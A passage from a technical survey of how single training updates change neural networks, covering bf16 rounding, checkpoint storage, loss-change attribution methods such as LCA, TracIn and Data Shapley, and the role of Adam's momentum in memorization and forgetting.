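| π0.5 | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gap widens at the lower rates, as expected if rounding erases the smaller steps. The two largest gaps come from undertrained models, though, and the first of these shrinks to 4.2 points if the robot plans again after every ten actions instead of every 50. Storing the weights in bf16 also put Adam's moments in bf16, and Singh didn't test the two separately. The problem was hard to detect from the training loss, which in the last row of the table still fell to 0.25 without the copy, compared with 0.19 with it.

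### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$. For weights smaller than about 0.002, the gap between neighbouring bf16 values is smaller than this tolerance, so the test can miss changes in the stored numbers. For example, a weight that doubled from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ would count as unchanged.

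Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight $w$ as unchanged from its later value $\hat w$ if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3} \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 (0.39%) of the larger one, so any pair that passes this test is identical. Comparing the stored bits gives the same answer. The test is safe only for bf16 values, because on master weights it would miss the 0.03% step in the worked example.

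With this test, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of the weights in released models were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The stored files therefore do show the contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but training may still have changed the weights that look unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and the 32-bit measurements show nearly every weight changing at each step. Supervised fine-tuning also tends to use higher learning rates, which would produce some of the contrast by itself.

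Zhu and colleagues don't think precision is the whole explanation. Their training software kept the optimizer's averages in 32 bits, so small changes could add up, but they could also cancel. If a weight near 0.01 changed by $10^{-6}$ in a random direction at each of 300 steps, it would typically end up about 0.000017 from where it started, too small a difference to show in the bf16 copy.

Zhu and colleagues' better evidence is about where the visible changes fall. They compared pairs of runs among five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. For each pair, they divided the number of positions that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. The ratio averaged about 0.58 in the block they reported, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of that overlap, because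 all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights show changes most easily. Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weights in some layers without altering the model's output, and the overlap there fell to chance. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But the rotation also changed the size of the weight at each position, and therefore its rounding threshold, so the experiment doesn't rule out rounding as the explanation.

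The evidence supports only the narrower claim that reinforcement learning at a low learning rate leaves many bf16 values unchanged. Testing whether it concentrates its real changes in a subnetwork requires 32-bit displacements, and most published checkpoints don't include the weights needed to compute them. Rounding also distorts estimates of how much a weight change matters, so *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) treats its figures for the sparsest saved changes as upper bounds.

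### What it costs to store

The 32-bit weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take 28 GB, at four bytes per parameter. The two Adam moments take another 28 GB each, so a full state takes 84 GB. The bf16 weights alone take 14 GB. A training batch is much smaller, at about 8 MB for Pythia.

For a single planned comparison, the researcher needs the full state before the update and the master weights after it, which together take 112 GB. Storage becomes a problem when the researcher doesn't know in advance which step will be interesting and has to save states across a long stretch of training.

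| Method | Storage for 1,000 consecutive updates | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Full state at every step | 84 TB | Any state at once, ready for control updates |
| One full state, then 32-bit weights at every step | 28 TB | Every displacement, but no later state from which to run controls |
| bf16 weights, then only the values that change | About 120 GB | Every bf16 state, without the hidden changes |
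| Full state every 100 updates, with replay | 840 GB | Any state, after at most 100 replayed updates |

Storing 32-bit differences instead of weights saves little space before compression, because almost every entry is nonzero. The savings are much larger in bf16, where Miahi and Belilovsky reduced a 14 GB checkpoint to an average of 108 MB per update by recording only the positions that changed and their new values. Overwriting the old values, rather than adding differences to them, keeps rounding errors from building up, so a long chain of these patches reproduces the bf16 weights exactly. Ruan and colleagues used a similar method to make the files for Qwen3-8B 79 times smaller. Both teams wanted to send new weights quickly to the machines that generate answers. Those machines run in bf16, so the patches can leave out changes too small to appear in that format, but a researcher studying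 single updates needs those changes.

Of the methods that keep the 32-bit weights, replay saves the most space, but it takes computing time and works only if the replay is exact or nearly so. An error at the first replayed step can grow over the next 99. Xia and colleagues therefore have the training program record a short digital fingerprint of the state at each step, along with the loss and the size of the update. These records take up almost no space, and researchers can use them to find the first step at which a replay differs from the original run.

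## Dividing the loss change among parameters and training examples

Accurately saved states from before and after an update show how far each weight moved and how much a probe's loss changed, but not which movements lowered the loss. A researcher can find out by dividing the loss change among the weights, or among the training examples whose gradients moved them. The first-order estimate is the easiest way to do either, but it becomes unreliable when the gradient changes much between the two states.

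### From the first-order estimate to the exact change

Suppose the weights move in a straight line from the pre-update state to the post-update state. If $s$ is the fraction of the distance covered, the weights along the way are $\theta_t + s\Delta_t$, and the loss changes at the rate $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t + s\Delta_t)^\top \Delta_t$. The first-order estimate assumes that the rate at the start holds all the way. Written as a sum over the weights, it is

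$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)^\top \Delta_t = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\Delta_{t,i}$$

In practice the rate varies along the line, and integrating it gives the exact change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) = \sum_i \Delta_{t,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t + s\Delta_t)\, ds$$

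Both sums have one term per weight, so they also divide the loss change among the weights. In the exact version, a weight's share is its displacement times its average gradient along the line.

The two versions can differ a lot. For example, a model with weights $a$ and $b$ and loss $(a^2 + 10b^2)/2$ has a loss of 0.70 at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.15 moves the weights to $a = 0.85$ and $b = -0.1$.

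| | Weight $a$ | Weight $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient before the update | 1 | 2 | |
| Displacement | −0.15 | −0.30 | |
| First-order estimate | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| Average gradient along the line | 0.925 | 0.5 | |
| Exact change | −0.13875 | −0.15 | −0.28875 |

The first-order estimate is a fall of 0.75, which is more than the whole loss. Most of the error comes from $b$, which moves past its best value of zero. The first two thirds of its movement lower the loss by 0.20, and the last third raises it by 0.05. The estimate leaves out this rise because it uses a fixed gradient of 2, when the gradient actually falls to −1. As a result, $b$ accounts for 80% of the fall under the estimate but only 52% under the integral.

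Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used these sums in loss change allocation to follow every weight through training. Instead of computing the integral exactly, they average the gradient at three points using Simpson's rule:

$$\bar g = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + 4\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_t + \theta_{t+1}}{2}\right) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

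For $b$ this is (2 + 4 × 0.5 − 1)/6 = 0.5, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. For neural networks the rule is approximate, so Lan and colleagues split the line into shorter pieces until the error per update was below 0.001. In one of their networks, the first-order shares added up to almost 13 times the actual fall in loss over training. Across all their set-ups, the first-order total was off by 75% to 4,250%, while the total computed with the rule was off by less than 0.3%.

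With adjacent checkpoints, a researcher can run the same check by comparing the sum of the shares with the measured loss change. Agreement confirms the total but not how it is divided, which also depends on the path assumed between the checkpoints. For the loss $ab$, moving both weights from 1 to 0 lowers the loss by 1, and a straight path gives each weight half the credit. If $a$ moves first, it gets all the credit, because changing $b$ has no effect once $a$ is zero. Weights in successive layers of a network multiply each other similarly. A straight path is a natural choice for a single update, though not the only one, because the optimizer changes all the weights at once.

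### Weights and layers that hurt

Lan and colleagues trained four small image classifiers. A three-layer fully connected network and LeNet learned to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST, and AllCNN and ResNet-20 learned to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The researchers measured the loss on the whole training set at every update. If they had used only the current batch, nearly every weight would have seemed to help, because under plain gradient descent a weight's first-order share of the change in that batch's loss is $-\eta g_i^2$, which is never positive.

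Of the weights that affected the loss, only 50% to 58% helped on the average update, meaning that their movement lowered the loss. Most weights helped about half the time, so no fixed group did the learning. One reason so many weights raised the loss is that weights oscillate. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction about every seven updates on average, as momentum carried it past the low point of the loss before it turned back. Batch noise also contributes. When Lan and colleagues used a tenth of the training set in each batch, the share of helpful weights in ResNet-20 rose from about 51% to 56%.

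These percentages ignore the size of each contribution, and a few weights contributed far more than the rest. A network can therefore learn quickly with barely more than half its weights lowering the loss. A weight that raised the loss between two adjacent checkpoints may well lower it in the next update.

A whole layer's share can also add up to an increase in loss over training. In ten runs of ResNet-20 trained with momentum, this happened for the first and last layers but no others. Lan and colleagues then froze each of these two layers at its random starting values. Freezing the first layer did not improve the loss, because the neighbouring layers then reduced it less. Freezing the last layer lowered the loss on both training and test images. The last layer of AllCNN also increased the loss, but freezing it made the final loss worse. A layer's share therefore does not reliably predict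 what would happen without its updates, since the other layers would train differently.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer of ResNet-20 raised the loss because it lagged behind the other layers. At a momentum of 0.9, each update uses gradients that are nine steps old on average. When they reduced the last layer's momentum so that it reacted to newer gradients, it began to lower the loss, and the layers next to it eventually began to raise it.

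### Dividing the change in language models

Lan and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per update to compute the gradient on the whole training set for ResNet-20, which has only 273,066 weights. Language models have far more weights and training data, so researchers measure the loss on a sample of text instead. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applied the first-order version to translation models, and researchers use a later extension called POLCA to look for breakthroughs that don't show up in the average loss curve.

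In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) computed the integral for EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had 37 checkpoints from its first training phase, but none were one update apart, so they simulated one update at each checkpoint on a batch of 3,072 sequences. They then divided the loss change on unseen text using 100 points along the line, which took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one graphics processor. The loss change averaged −0.000605, and the sum of the shares differed from the true change by about 0.00000004 on average.

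Up to about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After that, the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, became more important. Because the updates were simulated, these results describe how each checkpoint would respond to a typical batch rather than what any real update did.

The number of points on the line can matter. The same researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then tried to reconstruct its final answers by summing the shares over the whole run. They reproduced 75% of its answers with ten points per update and all of them with 100.

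### Influence of one training example

Dividing the change among examples would be easy if each update used only one, because the whole change would then belong to that example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call this quantity idealized influence. The idealized influence of training example $z$ on probe $z'$ is the fall in the probe's loss, summed over the updates that used $z$:

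$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\mathcal{L}(z', \theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(z', \theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the probe's loss during training. The practical method, TracIn, replaces each fall with its first-order estimate, which for gradient descent is

$$\eta_t\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z', \theta_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta_t)$$

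This dot product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$. It is symmetric, a property that *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) uses in a proof. At the same weights and learning rate, a step on a sentence about coffee should lower the loss on a sentence about tea by the same amount as a step on the tea sentence lowers the loss on the coffee sentence.

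In a network trained on MNIST, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual loss changes at individual steps. This is compatible with the large errors that Lan and colleagues found, because estimates that were all twice the actual change would still correlate perfectly with it. An error by a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking of examples, which is what Garima and colleagues mainly used their estimates for. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two competing methods.

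### Why one example affects another

Two gradients can have a large dot product for different reasons, and Ren's one-step decomposition separates them. It uses the model's logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model takes a gradient step on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the log-probabilities it assigns on another input $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

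The error signal $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on $x$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct answer's entry, so it is zero when the model is certain of that answer. If training penalizes an answer instead, the signal changes sign.

The similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ is the product of the gradients of the logits on the two inputs. It is near zero if the weights that affect one prediction have little effect on the other. In Ren's experiments on handwritten digits, its size stayed relatively stable during training.

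The last term, $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top(x')$, depends on the model's current prediction on $x'$. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, taking into account that probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of three words, "sugar", "milk" and "salt". On a training sentence about coffee, it gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the right answer is "sugar". The error signal is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose also that the learning rate times the similarity is 0.1 for each word's own logit and zero between different words. The logits on a probe sentence then change by +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03.

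If the model gave "sugar" a probability of 0.1 on the probe, "milk" 0.6 and "salt" 0.3, the log-probability of "sugar" rises by 0.111 nats. "Salt" also becomes slightly more likely, even though its logit fell. If the model had already given "sugar" 0.9, "milk" 0.06 and "salt" 0.04, the same logit changes would raise the log-probability of "sugar" by only 0.012 nats. So an update may barely change a probe's loss because the model already gave the correct word a high probability, even if the training sentence and the probe are closely related.

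For the probe's correct answer, the decomposition gives the same number as TracIn's first-order estimate. It is harder to apply to language models because a text contains many predictions rather than one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, but considers only the first token of the response.

### Dividing credit within a batch

For a batch of $B$ examples, TracIn assigns each example the dot product computed with its own gradient, divided by $B$. These shares add up to the first-order estimate for the batch, but not to the measured change in loss. Garima and colleagues did not extend idealized influence to batches because they saw "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" among the examples.

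The two-weight model shows the difficulty. Suppose its update came from a batch of two examples, P and Q. P moved $a$ by −0.15 and $b$ by −0.20, and Q moved only $b$, by −0.10. The table shows how much each example lowered the loss.

| Way of dividing the credit | P | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.750 |
| P applied first, then Q | 0.339 | −0.050 | 0.289 |
| Q applied first, then P | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.289 |
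| Average of the two orders | 0.239 | 0.050 | 0.289 |
| Straight-line integral | 0.239 | 0.050 | 0.289 |

If Q comes first, it moves $b$ closer to zero and lowers the loss by 0.150. If P comes first, it brings $b$ to zero, so Q overshoots and raises the loss by 0.050. Both orders account for the whole change exactly, and the real update has no order, so a researcher has to choose a rule for dividing the change.

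The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages each participant's contribution over all possible orders. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply it to every update of a training run and add up the results. Trying all the orders would take far too long, so they use a second-order approximation. With $g_z$ for the gradient of example $z$, and the division by batch size included in $\eta$, the change in the probe's loss due to $z$ is

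$$\phi_z \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z')^\top g_z + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H \sum_{j} g_j$$

A negative value means the example lowered the loss. The first term is TracIn's estimate with its sign reversed. In the second term, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of the probe's loss, and the sum runs over the whole batch. This term adjusts an example's credit for its interaction with the others. If the batch contains several near-copies of a text, the formula divides the credit among them, whereas leave-one-out replay could make each copy look useless because the others would have the same effect without it. For a quadratic loss, the formula gives exactly the same shares as the straight-line integral, so the last two rows of the table agree.

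Wang and colleagues tested the approximation on GPT-2 small, an early language model they trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For single updates, the first-order error was generally below 10% and the second-order error below 4%. These errors are much smaller than those in the 2019 image networks, so the first-order estimate may be good enough for some language-model updates. They also found a way to compute the first-order values with almost no extra training time, while computing the second-order values roughly doubled the training time.

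About 16% of the training texts were harmful to the loss on validation text, according to their values. After Wang and colleagues removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, whether they used first-order or second-order values. This is good evidence that the values are meaningful for large groups of texts, but it doesn't show that the value of any single text at a single step is right. Their fast method works only for plain gradient descent, so they used that as a stand-in for Adam.

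*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes the method's need for validation texts before training starts as a key limitation. This is less of a problem when a researcher compares two saved states, because they can compute the gradients for a new probe at any time.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores a training example by how far its update moves the model towards its final weights, so it doesn't need a probe. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score peaked around step 40,000, and the proportion of examples that moved the model away from its final weights grew late in training. The score depends on where the run ended, and an update that moves the model away from its final weights may still lower the loss.

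### An exact division for Adam

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-line integral to divide the loss change from an update made by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Each training sequence in the batch gets one share, the optimizer history gets another, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gets the last. The optimizer history's share can be divided further by the age of the gradients in it. Each share is the dot product of the probe's average gradient along the line with the corresponding part of the displacement.

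These shares add up exactly to the loss change, but they don't show what would have happened without a given sequence. Removing it would also change Adam's scaling of the step and any gradient clipping, which the division treats as fixed. Eichin and colleagues (2025) tested how well shares from this kind of division predicted the causal effects of training data on small image classifiers. The shares did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the methods did well.

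The 2026 team applied the division to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 64 sequences that the finished model had memorized and 64 that it had not. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They inserted these sequences into simulated updates at the public checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimizer's averages. The team therefore estimated the average that sets the step size and left out the optimizer history, which they acknowledge could bias the results.

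Each share is the product of the probe's sensitivity to weight changes, the size of the update part, and the cosine of the angle between the probe's gradient and the update part. The angle was the most informative of the three. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the cosine between a sequence's own update and its average gradient was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for memorized sequences that appeared less often, and about 0.18 for sequences that were not memorized. Updates from the rest of the batch tended to raise the loss on the frequent memorized sequences and had little effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is why some sequences need repetition to stay memorized.

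### Credit does not show where an ability is stored

A weight's share measures how its change in one update affected the loss, not how much the model depends on that weight. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of ResNet-20, the layer's share was zero throughout training, even though every prediction still passed through it.

In the Pythia models, a large part of the credit for memorization went to the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Setting the most credited embedding weights to zero made predictions on ordinary text break down at the same rate as predictions on the memorized sequences. If the embeddings stored those sequences, this should have erased them and left other text alone. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the credit was a by-product of training rather than a sign of storage.

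Credit was more useful with the embeddings excluded. In the model with 1 billion parameters, setting the most credited 0.002% of the remaining weights to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the memorized sequences, while the loss on ordinary text rose by less than 0.1 nats. Those weights were chosen using the same 64 sequences, though, so the test doesn't show whether the model would also stop reproducing other memorized texts. The test shows that the model needs these weights to reproduce the texts, but the texts may be stored elsewhere. Disabling a single attention head in the first layer had nearly the same effect, and such a head might only pass on the context that later layers use to retrieve a text.

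The small transformer that learned addition shows that the credit assigned to layers at one stage of training can be misleading about which layers are important. The model first memorized its training problems and only much later began to solve new ones. Towards the end of training, the influence of the middle layers was falling while that of the input embeddings was still growing slightly. Eichin and colleagues then copied only the attention layer and the first feed-forward layer from the trained model into a new one with otherwise random weights. The new model learned to solve unseen problems within 200 steps, without a long period of memorization first.

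## Separating the current batch from the optimizer's memory

Eichin and colleagues had to leave out the optimizer history for Pythia, but that history can account for most of the displacement in a real run. According to *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025), the adaptive optimizers commonly used for large language models, including Adam and AdamW, all have an exponentially decaying memory of past gradients.

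### The two parts of an Adam update

The running averages that Adam keeps of the gradients and their squares are its first moment $m_t$ and second moment $v_t$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient after any clipping, and the decay $\beta_1$ is usually 0.9. Adam moves each weight by $-P_t m_t$. The scaling $P_t$ is roughly the learning rate divided by the square root of $v_t$, with a correction for early steps. Substituting the formula for $m_t$ splits the displacement:

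$$\Delta_t = h_t + c_t + r_t, \qquad h_t = -\beta_1 P_t\, m_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = -(1-\beta_1) P_t\, g_t$$

The history part $h_t$ comes from earlier batches, and the current part $c_t$ comes from the current step's batch. The remainder $r_t$ is mostly rounding error, plus weight decay if the optimizer uses it.

If a weight has a stored average of 0.5, a current gradient of −2 and a scaling of 0.001, its new average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. The history part moves the weight by −0.00045 and the current part by +0.0002, so the weight falls by 0.00025. Someone who looked only at the two checkpoints would think the batch had pushed the weight down, when it had pushed it up.

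Like the division by Eichin and colleagues, the split treats the scaling as given, even though the current gradient also contributes to $v_t$. An unusually large gradient therefore shrinks both the history part and its own part of the update.

### Most of a batch's effect comes later

If the scaling stays fixed, a gradient has a weight of 0.1 in its own step, 0.09 in the next, 0.081 in the one after that, and so on. These weights add up to 1. After $k$ steps, the batch has made $1-\beta_1^k$ of its total contribution, which is 10% after one step, about 52% after 7 and 90% after 22. In plain gradient descent, a batch makes its whole contribution in the first step.

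If successive gradients were identical, the current batch would supply a tenth of the displacement between adjacent checkpoints. If the gradients had similar sizes but pointed in unrelated directions, it would supply on average 19% of the displacement's squared length ($1 - 0.9^2$), and older batches would supply the other 81%. A leave-one-out control cancels most of the effect of older batches, but it still measures only the first tenth of the example's contribution, since the rest arrives in later updates.

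The order of the batches matters too. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) calculates that by the end of a window of 16 AdamW steps, the first gradient has a total weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100. Sweeney also replayed the same batches in different orders from one saved state. The variance between the results grew roughly with the square of the learning rate when the optimizer had momentum, and with the fourth power under plain gradient descent. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces this noise much more slowly with momentum. Two forked runs need the same batches in the same order.

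Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, compared pairs of runs that started from the same state, differed in the gradient of a single update and then trained on the same later batches. In two small image classifiers, the effect on the loss after the first step correlated only moderately with the largest effect within 12 steps (rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.57). They also built a simpler mathematical model in which they could change one part of the state at a time. In that model, a change to the weights had its largest effect about 6 steps later, a change to the first moment about 16 steps later, and a change to the second moment about 26 steps later. A batch that has little effect on the loss after one update may therefore still raise or lower it within the next few dozen updates.

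Methods that ignore this memory misjudge which examples matter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one example from one AdamW update, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in the final loss. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the recorded changes, while estimates that tracked both of AdamW's moments reached 0.73. Both approaches failed on a small image network at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, where the better one reached only 0.09.

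*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shapley division of each update to Adam by holding the optimizer's state fixed. Its values have a correlation above 0.99 with the actual contributions within a step. However, the method adds up single-step effects, so it leaves out the effect of a batch's gradient on later updates.

### Why a freshly reset optimizer is different

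*Adam on Local Time* (2024) explains that Adam corrects for its moments starting at zero by dividing each by $1-\beta^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the start. At the first step, the corrected first moment is exactly the current gradient, and the square root of the corrected second moment is its absolute value. Every weight with a noticeable gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate, in a direction determined by the current batch alone. At the second step, the corrected first moment is 47% the first batch's gradient and 53% the second's.

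The change between two adjacent checkpoints taken right after a reset therefore comes entirely from the current batch, but it is a poor example of an ordinary update because a tiny gradient moves a weight as far as a large one. If the program clears the moments but keeps a high step count, the correction no longer works, and with the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first step is about three times the learning rate.

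Optimizer resets are common. *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) reports that the code of existing continual-learning methods typically keeps the model's weights but resets the optimizer at the start of each task. Anyone who resumes training from published weights without the optimizer's state also resets it. One remedy is to train for a while before measuring. Liu and Li first ran 500 updates on each of their Pythia models so that both of the optimizer's moments had built up.

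The effect also depends on which moment a researcher clears. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), clearing only the first moment barely improved a game-playing agent's performance, clearing only the second improved it considerably, and clearing both worked best.

### Two ways to lose an old answer

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, used the split between history and current gradient to study how a model forgets one task while learning another. They trained Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B to classify the sentiment of short texts for 600 updates, then to classify news by topic for 128 more, without resetting Adam in between. The models answered with a single token, and the second task had two versions, one whose answer tokens overlapped with the first task's ("shared") and one whose answer tokens didn't ("disjoint"). They ran each model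 on both versions with three random seeds, for a total of 18 training runs, or trajectories.

For an old question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a set $S$ of possible old answers, the loss has two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x,\, S)}_{\text{confusion}} \; \underbrace{-\log p(S \mid x)}_{\text{leakage}}$$

Confusion measures how badly the model tells the old answers apart. Leakage measures how much probability has moved from the old answers to other tokens. Suppose the old answers are "good" and "bad", and "good" is correct. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. After some training on the new task, these fall to 0.4 and 0.1.

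| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "good" among the old answers | 0.667 | 0.800 | |
| Probability of any old answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Confusion (nats) | 0.405 | 0.223 | −0.182 |
| Leakage (nats) | 0.105 | 0.693 | +0.588 |
| Total loss (nats) | 0.511 | 0.916 | +0.405 |

The model has become better at choosing between the two sentiment answers but less likely to give either. Someone looking only at the total loss could wrongly conclude that it has lost the ability to classify sentiment.

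Ruscio and colleagues found this pattern in most of their runs. Leakage rose in all 18 trajectories, while confusion fell in 16. In two SmolLM2 runs, confusion fell enough to lower the total loss. With disjoint answers, all three Pythia runs ended with zero accuracy on the old task, yet when the choice was limited to the old answers, the models still picked the right one 63%, 78% and 81% of the time.

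Leakage was greater with disjoint answers in all nine pairs of runs, as one would expect if probability moves to the new task's labels. But the new task's instructions also differed between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

### Which gradients caused the leakage

To find out which part of the updates was responsible, Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 of the trajectories, 1,664 updates in all. At every update they made a first-order estimate of how much each part changed the leakage on 32 test texts, then added up the estimates. By this measure, history increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it in all 13 replays. The replays include all six Qwen runs, but the other seven were the first Pythia and SmolLM2 runs to finish, so the sample isn't balanced between the two versions of the task.

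The largest change came from Qwen seed 61 with disjoint answers:

| Contribution over 128 updates | Change in leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| History | +11.183 |
| Current gradient | −2.709 |
| Residual | +2.062 |
| Measured total | +10.536 |

The residual is the measured change minus the two first-order sums. It contains the effect of finite steps, because the leakage gradient changes while the weights move. It also contains the effect of the remainder $r_t$ and any numerical error. The residual was positive in all 13 replays, so the first-order estimates understated the leakage each time.

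The residual can even determine whether leakage rises or falls. In Pythia seed 52 with shared answers, history contributed +0.667 and the current gradient −1.131, which predicts a fall of 0.464 nats. Leakage actually rose by 0.136 because the residual was +0.599. History and the current gradient consistently oppose each other in their local directions, but their sum doesn't always explain the final change.

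History can be divided further by the age of its gradients, since a gradient from $j$ steps ago is still in the first moment with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9^j$. For the same Qwen run, the +11.183 nats break down as follows:

| Source of the stored gradients | Change in leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| New task, 1–4 updates old | −3.374 |
| New task, 5–16 updates old | +12.292 |
| New task, 17 or more updates old | +2.137 |
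| Old task, left over from before the switch | +0.128 |

In every replay, both older groups pushed towards leakage. The youngest group pushed against it in 12 of the 13, like the current gradient. Gradients left over from the old task contributed little, so clearing the momentum at the task switch would have prevented very little leakage. This fits a result from *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), where optimizers that cleared their momentum at every task change were still less stable than the paper's proposed method.

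Strangely, new-task gradients protect the old answers when fresh but erode them a few steps later. Ruscio and colleagues found that the effect of the optimizer's history varied mainly because the history's direction changed, not because its size or the size of the old task's gradient did. They don't claim that age itself is the cause. Another possible cause is overshooting, which Lan and colleagues saw with momentum. If it happened here, the current gradient would be correcting a movement that the older gradients were still driving.

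Earlier batches also have a lasting effect on the loss. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the first-order estimate from one update could predict whether the next update would be harmful, meaning that it raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. They scored the estimate by how often it ranked a harmful update above a harmless one, so chance would score 0.5. For Pythia, the score was 0.92 with Adam but 0.39 with plain gradient descent. With Adam, harm at one step often continues from the step before, even though the batch is new.

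### Resetting the momentum

These sums show an association between history and leakage. To test whether history causes leakage, Ruscio and colleagues set the first moment to zero at a chosen update and kept the weights, batch, second moment and step count the same. This leaves only the current part, which is usually much shorter than the full displacement. They therefore stretched it to the original length, separately in each block of the model, so that the two updates differed only in direction.

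The immediate effects were mixed. These three examples come from update 8 in SmolLM2, and each number is a change in test loss, in nats.

| Optimizer and seed | Old task, history kept | Old task, reset | New task, history kept | New task, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 21 | +0.080 | −0.036 | +0.040 | −0.911 |
| Adam, 22 | −0.038 | −0.012 | −0.271 | −0.050 |
| Momentum SGD, 23 | +0.100 | −0.275 | −0.218 | −0.412 |

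Stored gradients hurt performance on the old task in the first and third cases but improved performance on both tasks in the second. They therefore affect what the model retains, but whether they help or hurt depends on the state of the run.

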